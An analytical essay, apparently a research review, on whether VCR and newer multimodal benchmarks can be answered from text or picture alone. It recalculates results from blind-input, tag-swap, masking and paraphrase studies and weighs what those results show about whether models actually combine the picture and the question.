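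The diner item shows how this could work. Only one of its four answers, the one about the pancakes, mentions food, and the picture shows a server bringing food to a table. A model could choose correctly without knowing that the question was about pointing. The item is harder with only the text, because pointing fits the answer about giving directions at least as well as the one about the pancakes.

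Li and colleagues also found that pretraining on captioned images, which teaches a model to match text with pictures, improved their models' retrieval of matching images and captions by 6 to 13 points but added only 1 to 3.5 points on VCR's subtasks. They conclude that VCR needs fine-grained reasoning, which matching doesn't teach. But if matching were of little use on VCR, the scores without the question would be much lower. It seems more likely that the models learn most of the matching they need from VCR's 213,000 training questions. Their training curves support this, since models with and without pretraining reached a similar level after enough steps. Li and colleagues also point out that VCR's film stills look unlike typical captioned photographs, which would make pretraining less useful.

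### Does the full score require combining them?

A test of reasoning about a scene should contain items that need the picture and the question together. A rough calculation gives the minimum number of such items in VCR, though the scores don't measure the actual number directly.

Suppose that a model either knows the answer to an item or guesses among the four options. If $a$ is its accuracy, the share of items it knows is $k = (a - 0.25)/0.75$. For UNITER on answers, that gives 46.1% of items from the text alone and 45.7% from the picture alone. If the two sets of items are independent, the share it knows by at least one route is

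$$1 - (1 - 0.461)(1 - 0.457) \approx 0.71.$$

A system that used whichever route worked on each question, and guessed on the rest, would score about 78%. UNITER scored 74.4% with the full input. On rationales, the same calculation gives 82%, and UNITER scored 76.9%.

Two separate strategies, each using only one part of the input, could together score at least as high as UNITER does with the full input. This doesn't prove that UNITER works that way. The same items are probably easy for both strategies, in which case the two together would cover fewer items and UNITER would have to combine the inputs on some of the rest. A real model also cannot identify which of its answers are guesses. Still, UNITER's 74.4% on VCR answers is weaker evidence that it combines the inputs than it appears, because that score could be reached without combining them.

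### Hiding the question from newer models

Picture-to-option matching also occurs outside VCR. In the Polish benchmark *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, people wrote the questions and answers by hand for each image. Six model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45% to 66% on its multiple-choice items with full input. They scored 40% to 56% when given the picture and the options but no question. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell only from 61.3% to 53.0%.

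Luck explains almost none of this, since random guessing scores only 0.4%. The benchmark presents every item once for each rotation of the options and counts it as correct only if the model is right every time. During construction, the team also looked for questions that models could answer without reading them. When models got one right more than about 60% of the time this way, an annotator reviewed it and often wrote more plausible wrong options. The remaining scores suggest that it is hard to write three wrong options that fit a picture as well as the right one does.

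This weakens the case against adversarial matching in particular. Adversarial matching borrows distractors from other pictures, which gives the correct option an obvious advantage, but models can also exploit the fit between picture and option when people write the distractors.

A model may also succeed without the question by inferring it from the rest of the input. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave language models only the answer options from text benchmarks. Across four models and three datasets, the models beat a majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and they could sometimes infer the question from the options. A strong model that sees a picture and four options may do the same and then answer the question it has inferred. UNITER is much less likely to be able to do this than the models of 2026.

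### Frontier models without images

Nobody appears to have published a blind test of a current model on VCR or on A-OKVQA, a later set of knowledge and commonsense questions about photographs. The evidence on newer models comes from other benchmarks, mostly on academic or medical subjects.

The study that drew the most attention is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford team tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5-Pro and Gemini 3-Pro on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They removed the images or video frames but left the prompts unchanged, so a typical prompt still told the model to answer from the image and select exactly one option. The models often described images they had never received, which the team calls a mirage.

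The team calculated a mirage score for each model and benchmark by dividing blind accuracy by normal accuracy. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across the six benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These ratios make the models look more independent of the images than they are, because chance counts as retained accuracy. A model that scores 80% with images and 25% without them on four-option questions has kept nothing, yet its mirage score is 31%. On VQA-RAD, where the questions are yes-or-no, coin flipping gives 50%, so a model with a normal accuracy of 75% would have a mirage score of 67% with no information at all. Subtracting the chance rate $c$ from both accuracies removes this effect:

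$$\frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{sighted}} - c}$$

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, which is enough to calculate this for three benchmarks. The last column assumes four options for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two, in line with the paper's descriptions.

| Benchmark | Model | Blind | Sighted | Mirage score | Kept above chance |
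|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
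| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Models keep between a quarter and two thirds of their useful accuracy without the images, which is a lot for tests of visual understanding. MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could solve. But the counts don't support one of the paper's headline claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from adding images for every model and benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% blind and gained 36.7 points from the images, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% blind and gained 39.9 points.

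Gemini-3-Pro also scored lowest without the images and highest with them on all three benchmarks. At least within this small group, the best model depended most on the images.

VCR looks worse than these benchmarks by the same measure. UNITER kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy on VCR answers and 84% on rationales. The comparison is uneven because UNITER had been trained on VCR and could have learned patterns in its text, while the Stanford team tested the frontier models without further training.

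### A text-only model that beat radiologists

A model trained on a benchmark's text can score well without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues showed this with ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of its public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, the model outscored all the frontier models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it can't have memorised the questions in pretraining.

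This experiment is similar to training BERT on VCR without pictures, but the result reflects worse on the benchmark. It shows that regularities in ReXVQA's questions and options are enough for a model to reach a winning score. The frontier models hadn't had the same training, so the result doesn't show that they used those regularities. The radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 of the questions either, and they were presumably trying to read the X-rays.

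### Telling the model that the image is missing

The wording of the prompt affects a model's score on a blind test. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 again, this time telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess with a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored lower with the new prompt in 23 of the 30 subject categories, higher in 5, and the same in 2.

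The team suggests that a model answering as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told the image is missing. That is possible, but they tested only one model this way, and the added instruction might instead have made it more cautious or reduced its effort. Whatever the explanation, a blind test that tells the model the image is missing can underestimate how many of a benchmark's questions can be answered from the text alone, and many benchmark builders use such tests to check their questions.

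Another of their experiments points towards familiarity with the data. Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark.

### Removing the questions that models solve blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean as a remedy. It tests every model without images, discards each question that at least one model gets right, and compares the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

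Many of those questions were probably fine. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%, of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones. B-Clean runs each model only once, so its results don't show whether a correct answer was a lucky guess or the question could be answered without the hidden input. Repeating the blind run with the options in a different order would help tell these apart.

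The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance for five options. This can happen because the cleaning keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that can't make sense of the image and repeats its earlier answer is sure to be wrong. The team warns against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommends using them only to rank the models involved. Even the rankings are uncertain, because they can depend on a few questions. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 after cleaning, by 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions out of 428.

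### Responses and follow-up tests

Most published responses have extended the work rather than disputed it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took it as evidence that vision-language models are effectively blind, and added that they are not AGI. Asadi and colleagues claim less than Marcus does, and say they don't mean that models never use images. The gains of 17 to 40 points in the table above would be hard to explain if models never used the images.

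Some follow-ups measure how readily a model answers without an image, rather than how often it is right. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found that 14 models gave unsupported answers 57% to 75% of the time across ten kinds of visual question. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), only 9.2% of the answers that 28 models gave without images mentioned that necessary visual evidence was missing. These figures matter in practice, for example when a doctor's image fails to upload, but they are little help in judging whether a benchmark's questions need their pictures.

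How much accuracy models lose without images varies widely between benchmarks. The 28 models in *Science Edge Evaluation* averaged 35.5% with images and 21.0% without. On the Vietnamese exam questions of *VMMU* (2025), proprietary models averaged about 73% with images and 51.5% without, where chance was 25.9%. The paper attributes the correct answers without images to knowledge of the subject and the elimination of implausible options, and finds no sign that the models had memorised the exams. In *V-REX* (2025), most models fell close to chance without images on three of the four categories of question. The exception was navigation, where the wording seems to contain spatial clues. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten domains and finds that images added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy. An average over such different domains would hide most of this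 variation, and a result about chest X-rays or microscopy can't replace a test of VCR without images.

The closest test of a current model on visual commonsense is *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Its 522 questions have no answer options and ask about things that an image or video implies without showing, such as why someone stopped running after a bus. The best of 25 models, GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6% correctly with the images and videos, and 6.6% without them. Across three blind attempts, it got 67 questions right at least once but only 4 right every time. Most of these correct answers were to questions with two possible answers, where it seems to have guessed. The wording of a few questions gave away the answer. One asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the blind model correctly said a flash flood.

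The 6.6% is probably somewhat too low, because the blind run's prompt told the model to say if it lacked information and not to guess, whereas the Stanford prompts required an answer. But this difference is unlikely to explain most of the 47-point drop.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly sharp drop on questions from 21 existing benchmarks, grouped into six categories, one of which is commonsense and physics. Six smaller open models scored 40% to 69% with the images and 5% to 9% without. The team concludes that the text alone isn't enough to answer the questions. That goes a little too far, because they didn't test the larger models without the images, and a model that knows more might guess better.

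### What hiding an input can prove

If a model answers an item correctly without the picture, and not through luck or memorization, then the item can be answered without looking. The model may still use the picture when it has one, just as a person who could guess that a fire hydrant is red may still look before answering. Testing the model with a picture of a yellow hydrant would help show whether it uses the picture.

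In *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether text models ignore part of the input when they could do well without it. They used natural language inference datasets, where the hypothesis alone often gives away the label. They edited the premises of 600 examples and checked whether a model trained on such data changed its predictions. It often did, so it had learned to use the premise.

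The equivalent for VCR would be to keep an item's text and change the picture so that a different option becomes correct. Comparing accuracy with and without the picture can't replace this test. UNITER's 14.8-point gain on answers is a net figure, so it could hide many items where the picture led the model to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. It also leaves out every item that UNITER could have solved without the picture but solved by using it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly argues that a model's output doesn't show whether it relied on the image. It therefore compares the model's responses with and without the image and looks for traces of the difference in the model's internal representations.

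Training on questions that can be answered from the text alone is still a concern. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that on such data, a model that ignores the image can reach almost the same training loss as one that uses it. More data of the same kind won't change this. VCR's training set has the same problem to the extent that its questions give away their answers, which makes it poorly suited to teaching models to use the image or testing whether they do.

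If models drop to chance without the picture, the item requires the picture, but it may not require reasoning. For example, "What is [person1] holding?" is impossible to answer blind, but it takes only object recognition. Guo and colleagues had to reject such questions by hand, because a blind test doesn't separate them from questions that require an inference.

A dataset can also contain shortcuts when models score poorly on every partial input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* with artificial datasets, each containing a trivial pattern that models could detect only from the full input. They then found such patterns in SNLI, where simple cues from the premise helped a hypothesis-only model solve 15% of the examples that researchers had classed as hard.

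In a hypothetical visual version, every option names an object in the picture, and the correct option names the object nearest to the person tagged in the question. A model can't identify that object if either input is hidden, because the picture shows where the objects are and the question specifies the person. With both, it can get every item right by measuring distances between bounding boxes.

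## Which surface cues link the right answers to the questions?

Ye and Kovashka found that correct options in VCR tend to repeat the people and things that the question mentions. This link is much simpler than real inference from text, which probably also explains some of the accuracy that models keep without the picture.

In their example, the question is "What does [person1] think of [person2]'s dress?" and the correct answer is that [person1] thinks [person2] looks stunning in her dress. The distractors are "She does not approve", a statement that [person2] is a girl and girls like makeup, and a statement that [person1] is confused and annoyed by [person2] following her in the store. The correct answer repeats both person tags and the word "dress" from the question, which is more than any other option repeats. A model could choose it by matching words, without using the picture.

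Ye and Kovashka think right answers share words with their questions because people repeat a question's key words to give a complete answer. A distractor began as the answer to a different question, so it tends to repeat that question's words. Some models add a visual version of the same cue. R2C, for example, attaches the same image features to [person1] wherever the tag appears, so a question and an answer can match on those features too.

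### Counting shared tags

Ye and Kovashka report that the correct option shares the most person tags with the question in 67.8% of Q→A items and 65.2% of QA→R items. But a script that counts the overlap between question and options scores only 29%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, according to the study's code page, yekeren's *VCR-shortcut-effects-study*.

Ties almost certainly explain the difference. In the dress example, the distractor about the store also contains both tags, and only the word "dress" separates it from the correct answer. Let $c_i = 1$ if the correct option of item $i$ is among those with the most shared tags, and let $t_i$ be the number of options that tie for the most. A rule that picks one of the tied options without knowing the answer has an expected score of

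$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{t_i}.$$

If the correct option alone ranked first in 67.8% of items, the rule would score at least 67.8%. A score of 29% means the rule picks the correct option in only about 43% of the items where that option ranks first, as would happen if two or three options usually tied for first.

The code page prints six validation items in full, which is enough to try this by hand:

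| Question | Options tied for most shared tags | Correct option among them | Chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is [2] going? | 3 | Yes | 1/3 |
| What are [1,2] feeling? | 2 | No | 0 |
| How is [1] feeling? | 4 | Yes | 1/4 |
| How does [1] feel right now? | 3 | Yes | 1/3 |
| What do [2,3] appear to be doing? | 2 | Yes | 1/2 |
| What is [1] planning on doing? | 1 | No | 0 |

The correct option has the most shared tags in four of the six items (67%), but it always ties with at least one other option. On average, 2.5 of the four options have the highest count, so an option chosen at random would be among them 62.5% of the time. Picking at random among those top options would score about 24%, slightly worse than guessing among all four, so the number of shared tags is a weak cue on its own. Six items picked as illustrations can't settle the exact figures for the whole dataset, but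 they show that 25% is the wrong baseline for the 67.8%.

Ties are probably common because adversarial matching often gives a distractor a tag that the new question already uses.

### Counting shared words

Words other than tags may be a stronger cue to the right answer. Wang and colleagues counted the words and phrases of up to three words that each option shared with the question. The correct answer had more matches than any distractor in 66.29% of Q→A items, and a distractor had the most in 29.16%. They report that always picking the option with the most matches scores 66.29% without any training.

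The 66% figure is hard to believe. BERT, trained on the same questions and options, scored 53.8%, and the later models that Li and colleagues tested without pictures scored about 60%. All of these models received every shared word as input and could have learned to count them. Wang and colleagues' own text-only model did score higher, at 67.20%. The same paper's counts for another dataset, SNLI-VE, also have a problem. The correct option supposedly leads in 69.77% of items and a wrong one in 45.40%. By the paper's definition these cases can't overlap, yet they add up to 115%. The 66% remains doubtful until someone reruns the count, which would be easy because VCR's validation data are public.

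The items on which models are confident provide better evidence that they learn the cue. Wang and colleagues selected the items on which their text-only and picture-only models were more than 90% confident. In 78% of these items, the correct answer had the most matches with the question.

To test whether models still need the cue when they have the full input, Wang and colleagues built VCR-Fair, a subset of about 2,700 validation items. In these items, the options have similar numbers of matches, and none of three partial-input models chose correctly with more than 25% confidence. The researchers then altered the text and images of these items to make a harder set, VCR-Adv.

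| System | VCR validation | VCR-Fair | VCR-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | 66.3 | 48.7 | 43.9 |
| VL-BERT | 75.5 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| UNITER | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| VILLA | 78.3 | 76.7 | 74.1 |

The rule lost about 18 and 22 points, while the models lost only 2 to 5. With four options, a model's first choice always has at least 25% confidence, so the filter effectively kept items that all three partial-input models got wrong. The full models still got roughly three quarters of these right, which suggests that they were combining the picture and the question. Their drop is oddly small, though, because items that three related models all get wrong should be much harder than average.

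### Swapping tags and pronouns

Ye and Kovashka tested how much models depend on person tags by editing the validation items. They replaced person tags with pronouns in the correct option, and replaced pronouns and other people's tags with the question's tag in the distractors. For "Where is [2] going?", the correct "[2] is going into the store" became "He is going into the store", and the distractor "[1] is going to the bathroom" became "[2] is going to the bathroom". R2C chose the correct option before the edit and this distractor after it.

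They ran R2C and three later models on 16,154 edited questions about one person and 3,657 about a group, such as "What are [1,2] feeling?" The table gives accuracy before and after the edit.

| Model | Q→A, one person | QA→R, one person | Q→A, group | QA→R, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 64.5 → 58.5 | 67.8 → 62.0 | 62.2 → 59.7 | 66.9 → 65.4 |
| HGL | 69.8 → 66.1 | 70.8 → 64.5 | 69.2 → 67.5 | 70.7 → 69.8 |
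| TAB-VCR | 70.5 → 65.4 | 72.4 → 66.3 | 69.8 → 66.8 | 71.3 → 70.9 |
| B2T2 | 69.9 → 63.3 | 69.1 → 64.9 | 67.6 → 65.3 | 69.3 → 67.9 |

The models lost about 5 points on answers and 6 on rationales for questions about one person, but only about 2 and 1 for questions about groups. Ye and Kovashka suggest that writers were too lazy to list everyone in a group, so both correct answers and distractors tend to contain "they", which gives models less of a cue to exploit. This fits the smaller losses on group questions, but it also means the rule had less to change in those items.

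A loss of 5 points is modest. On answers about one person, the four models kept 88% of their above-chance accuracy. The 5 points probably overstate how much of the original score came from the cue, because the rule moves the cue to the wrong options instead of only deleting it. If a model slightly favors any option containing the question's tag, deleting the tag from every option would show how much that preference added to the score. Moving the tag to the distractors lowers the score further, because the preference then counts against the correct answer.

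Ye and Kovashka's results show that the edit created a new pattern. When they added edited items to B2T2's training data, the model scored 78.8% on edited questions about one person, about 10 points more than the ordinary B2T2 scores on unedited VCR. It had presumably learned that the option with the pronoun is usually correct.

The edit can also make items harder for legitimate reasons. When the question is where [2] is going, a person can reject "[1] is going to the bathroom" just by reading the question properly. Once the distractor is about [2], they need the picture to rule it out. In another item on the code page, the question is how [1] feels, and the correct answer is that he is tired and concerned. The rule changes the distractor "[2] is a bit upset" to "[1] is a bit upset", which may well be true. Ye and Kovashka assumed that such changes rarely matter because distractors have so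 little to do with the image, but they didn't check this by giving the edited items to people.

### Masking one word

Their other test hides a single token, meaning a word, tag or punctuation mark, in every option. To choose it, they trained a separate copy of B2T2 and looked for the token whose removal would hurt that copy most. If $P$ is the model's estimate that option $a$ is correct for picture $v$ and question $q$, $\Psi(a,i)$ is the option with token $i$ masked, and $C$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for a distractor, the chosen token is

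$$\arg\max_i \left[-C \log P(v,q,\Psi(a,i)) - (1-C)\log\left(1-P(v,q,\Psi(a,i))\right)\right].$$

In the correct option, this removes the token that most supports it. In a distractor, it removes the token that most clearly marks it as wrong. Ye and Kovashka also did the reverse, keeping only the three or five most important tokens of each option. These are the scores on answers:

| Model | All tokens | One masked | Only three kept | Only five kept |
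|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 63.8 | 49.8 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| HGL | 69.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| TAB-VCR | 69.9 | 54.9 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| B2T2 | 68.5 | 37.0 | 75.0 | 80.4 |

Ye and Kovashka conclude that the models base their decisions on very few words, many of them "content-free". Person tags made up 26% of the masked tokens, and full stops and pronouns were also common.

The results with three and five tokens don't support this, because the selection used the correct labels. B2T2 scored 68.5% with the whole answer and 80.4% with five tokens of it. Reading less can't by itself tell a model more about which answer is right, so the extra 12 points must come from the choice of tokens. Someone who knew the answer had, in effect, highlighted the best evidence in each option. Keeping three tokens at random, or three chosen without the labels, would have been a fairer test. (On rationales, where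 five tokens are a much smaller share of the text, R2C scored 55.3% with five tokens and 67.2% with all of them.)

The masked tokens also matter more than "content-free" suggests. In the six items on the code page, 15 of the 24 masks hide an informative noun, verb or adjective. For "How is [1] feeling?", the distractors lose the words "amused", "scared" and "uncomfortable", so nobody could rule them out. For "What do [2,3] appear to be doing?", the mask hides the word "dancing" in the correct answer, so a person would struggle with that item too.

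The position of the mask also helps predict the label. In four of the six correct options it hides the subject of the sentence, while in 14 of the 18 distractors it hides an informative word. This is probably why B2T2 scored 81.4% on the masked test when trained with masked items of this kind.

The masked test still gives some evidence that these models are fragile, since the three models that weren't used to choose the tokens lost 14 to 15 points on answers and 18 to 20 on rationales. Without a comparison in which random words are masked, it is unclear how much of the drop came from shortcuts.

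### Curriculum masking

Ye and Kovashka also tried to train a model that spreads its attention over more of each answer. Hiding random words during training forces a model to use the rest, but hiding too many leaves it with too little to learn from. Curriculum masking therefore starts high and decreases the share of hidden words as training goes on:

$$\text{masking ratio} = r_0\, e^{-k \cdot \text{steps}}$$

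In the best version, the ratio started at 30% and the decay rate $k$ was 0.00005, so the ratio fell to about 2.5% after 50,000 steps. The table compares this with other ways of training B2T2, all scored on answers.

| Training | Original | Tags swapped, one person | Tags swapped, group | One token masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 37.0 |
| Tag-swapped items added | 67.0 | 78.8 | 69.9 | 31.6 |
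| Items with chosen tokens masked added | 64.4 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 81.4 |
| Random masking, 5% | 69.3 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 48.8 |
| Random masking, 30% | 64.1 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| Curriculum masking | 69.9 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 54.5 |

Curriculum masking improved the model by 2.6 points on the tag-swapped questions about one person, but it improved the model by 1.4 points everywhere, which accounts for more than half of that gain. On the masked test it gained 17.5 points, but the model had been trained on options with missing words, and random masking at a constant 5% was enough to gain 12. Part of the original collapse on that test therefore probably came from the unfamiliar input.

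Edited items differ from anything in the training data, and models usually do worse on unfamiliar data, whether or not they rely on a shortcut. Ye and Kovashka acknowledge this but argue that shortcuts are a separate problem from distribution shift. Their evidence, in the table above, is that training on edited items helps with the same kind of edit but lowers the score on the original data, whereas curriculum masking improves both scores. They reason that if the edits only made the data unfamiliar, curriculum masking wouldn't fix the problem, because it doesn't train on those edits.

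The reply is only partly convincing. Curriculum masking could simply make a model generally more tolerant of odd inputs, which would also improve its results on both kinds of data. The smaller drop on group questions is probably better evidence for their view, because the cue is also weaker there.

### Paraphrasing everything

Paraphrasing changes the correct answer and the distractors alike, so it avoids transferring the cue to the wrong options. It also tests Ye and Kovashka's definition of reasoning more directly, since they expect a reasoning process to be robust to small changes in wording. In *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) used an online tool to replace verbs and nouns with synonyms in questions, answers and rationales. In some runs, they also further pretrained the model's BERT component on the rewritten text.

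| Model | Subtask | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten, after further pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | Q→A | 63.8 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| CCN | Q→A | 66.8 | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| TAB-VCR | Q→A | 69.9 | 56.4 | 60.3 |
| R2C | QA→R | 67.2 | 54.7 | 59.9 |
| CCN | QA→R | 70.6 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| TAB-VCR | QA→R | 72.2 | 60.5 | 66.1 |

These losses of 11 to 14 points are more than twice those from swapping tags. The models' weaknesses don't explain all of the loss, because the tool sometimes wrote bad English. For example, it turned "He's about to start singing" into "He's around to begin singing". People can probably work out what this means, but nobody measured how much it would slow or mislead them.

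Further pretraining recovered about a fifth to a third of the loss on answers and up to almost half of the loss on rationales. Unfamiliar wording was therefore part of the problem, and it may explain more of the loss than pretraining recovered, because the pretraining covered only the text and not the task. Li and colleagues conclude that the models overfit to VCR's language. That seems right for models of this generation, and it could be true even if the models used no particular shortcut.

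### Replacing tags at random

Shared tags do not seem to matter much. In their 2023 study of UNITER, VL-BERT and VILLA, Li and colleagues replaced every tag with a random other one, for example [table] with [person], and accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.9 points on answers and 0.1 to 0.6 on rationales. Removing the tags altogether lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 6.9 points on answers and about 4 on rationales, which they attribute to sentences losing their subjects.

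They take the small loss as a sign that the models barely use the link between a tag and its region of the picture. Many models first convert [person1] to a neutral word such as "person", which removes part of that link. Swapping one person for another then changes very little in the text.

What this implies for shared tags depends on whether the team replaced [person1] with the same new tag in the question and in the answers, which the study doesn't report. If they did, the overlap survived, and the models could have gone on matching tags without knowing who anyone was. That would fit well with Ye and Kovashka's findings. If they replaced each occurrence separately, they also destroyed the overlap, with little effect on the models. That would count against the findings, at least for these newer models.

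A result in *TAB-VCR* (2019) has the same ambiguity. Its model did better on items with more tags, and the paper infers that tags give a richer association between image and text. But more tags also give a question and its answer more chances to share one.

### Asking about someone else in the same picture

The best of these tests changes only the person in the question. Kim, Kang and Lee (2023) began *Examining Consistency of Visual Commonsense Reasoning based on Person Grounding* with a pilot that masked every person tag in about 22,000 validation items. All the models they tried still scored above 40%, even though the questions no longer identified whom they were about.

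They then built VCR-CS, a set of 159 pairs of questions. In one pair, the original question is whether [person5] will sit down on a chair, and the correct answer is "Yes, if she doesn't dance, she will sit soon." The new question asks the same about [person1], and the correct answer is now "No, she won't", which was a distractor for the original question. The picture and the four options stay the same. Five crowd workers checked every question, and the majority vote decided the label.

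The last column below, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the share of pairs that a model would get entirely right if success on one question were independent of success on the other.

| | Original | New person | Both right | Both right, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 62.9 | 41.5 | 21.4 | 26.1 |
| UNITER | 61.8 | 43.4 | 19.7 | 26.9 |
| VILLA | 61.2 | 42.8 | 20.4 | 26.2 |
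| VL-BART | 70.4 | 39.0 | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| VL-T5 | 69.2 | 42.1 | 23.9 | 29.1 |
| MERLOT-Reserve | 69.2 | 39.6 | 24.5 | 27.4 |
| People | 91.6 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 84.7 |

The models scored between 18 and 31.5 points lower on the new questions, while people did equally well on both sets. All six models also got both questions in a pair right less often than they would if their results on the two were independent. We would expect this if the models often gave the same answer whoever the question was about, since that answer can't be right for both questions.

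Most of the objections to the earlier tests don't apply here. The new questions are ordinary English, with one tag changed, and people have no trouble with them. Cues within the options, and between the options and the picture, are the same for both questions, so a model that relies on those alone must fail one of the two. But the set is small, with a standard error of about 4 points on each accuracy, so the order of the models means little. Its items are also unusual, because the distractors had to be true of somebody else in the picture. VILLA scores about 75% on VCR as a whole but only 61% on the original questions in this set.

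Kim and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with extra training, called PINT, which teaches the model to detect when someone has changed the person in a question and to fill in missing person tags. With VILLA as the base model, the share of pairs it got entirely right rose from 20.4% to 25.7%, or about eight more pairs, while answer accuracy on ordinary VCR fell from 74.8% to 74.0%. They suspect that the original model had gained some of its VCR score from spurious cues. If so, paying more attention to who is who can slightly lower a model's score on VCR, even though VCR is meant to test reasoning about people.

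### Removing items with shared words

In *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Zou, Jia and Bao (2025) selected items without the cue instead of changing the wording. They discarded items in which the question and the correct answer share words, and did the same for rationales. When certain words were common in the correct answers to questions with a particular verb, they limited how many items with those words they kept. This left a validation set of 1,045 items, VCR-OOD-QA ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"). A second set, VCR-OOD-VA, has 1,687 items and balances answer words against the objects in the picture.

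On VCR-OOD-QA, R2C scored 30.3% on answers, 31.0% on rationales and 9.7% combined, compared with 63.8%, 67.2% and 43.1% on ordinary VCR. MSGT, the best of the five models on the combined score, fell from 53.3% to 15.7%.

The missing cue explains only part of the drop. The team also cut the training set to 10,000 items, under 5% of the original, and a similar cut had lowered BERT's score on ordinary VCR items by 14 points. In the same paper, R2C scored only 36.9% on answers in a subset where questions and answers share words, against 31.3% where they don't. The cue therefore seems to account for 5 or 6 points of a fall of more than 30. On rationales the two subsets differ by 13.5 points, so shared words probably matter more there. Training the same models on 10,000 random VCR items and testing them on ordinary validation data would separate the effect of the smaller training set from that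 of the missing cue.

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy based on causal inference. They treat the dataset's regularities as a confounder $c$, which influences both the model's combined features $M$ and the answer $A$. An ordinary model weights each regularity by how often it occurs with the features at hand. The remedy, called backdoor adjustment, weights it by how common it is overall:

$$P(A \mid do(M)) = \sum_c P(A \mid M, c)\,P(c)$$

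Nobody can list every regularity, so the method uses 1,000 correct answers drawn at random from the training data in place of a full list. It adds a weighted average of their representations to the model's features. The method also pairs questions with the wrong pictures to make the model attend to the right ones.

With both parts, R2C's combined score on VCR-OOD-QA rose from 9.7% to 13.7%, and MSGT's rose from 15.7% to 18.4%. MSGT's score on ordinary VCR fell slightly, from 53.3% to 52.2%, much as VILLA's did with PINT.

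The gains may be real, but the causal explanation for them is doubtful. The weights on the 1,000 answers depend on the features of the item being answered, and the adjustment is supposed to remove that dependence. The loss for wrong pictures also looks odd as printed. It is lowest when the model gives the correct answer despite the wrong picture, which would teach the model to ignore pictures. The formula may contain a mistake, or the code may do something different.

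### Similar tests on current models

No published study seems to have run the tag swap, the paraphrases or VCR-CS on a current multimodal model. Tests on other benchmarks suggest that some surface changes now matter much less. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) presented the same options in four orders, and 94.1% of the models' choices stayed the same. Mean accuracy was 73.2% normally and 70.9% in the worst order. The models did better than chance from the text alone, but this explained only a minority of their normal performance.

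Changing the form of the options can have a larger effect. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) asks models to find inconsistencies in scientific papers, and it tested rewriting the answer options from ordinary sentences into JSON, a structured data format. With JSON options, models gained more from seeing the relevant parts of the paper, but they no longer matched human scores as they had with sentences. The paper infers that the sentences contained linguistic cues. The human participants saw only the sentences, so the comparison doesn't show how much harder the JSON version is to read.

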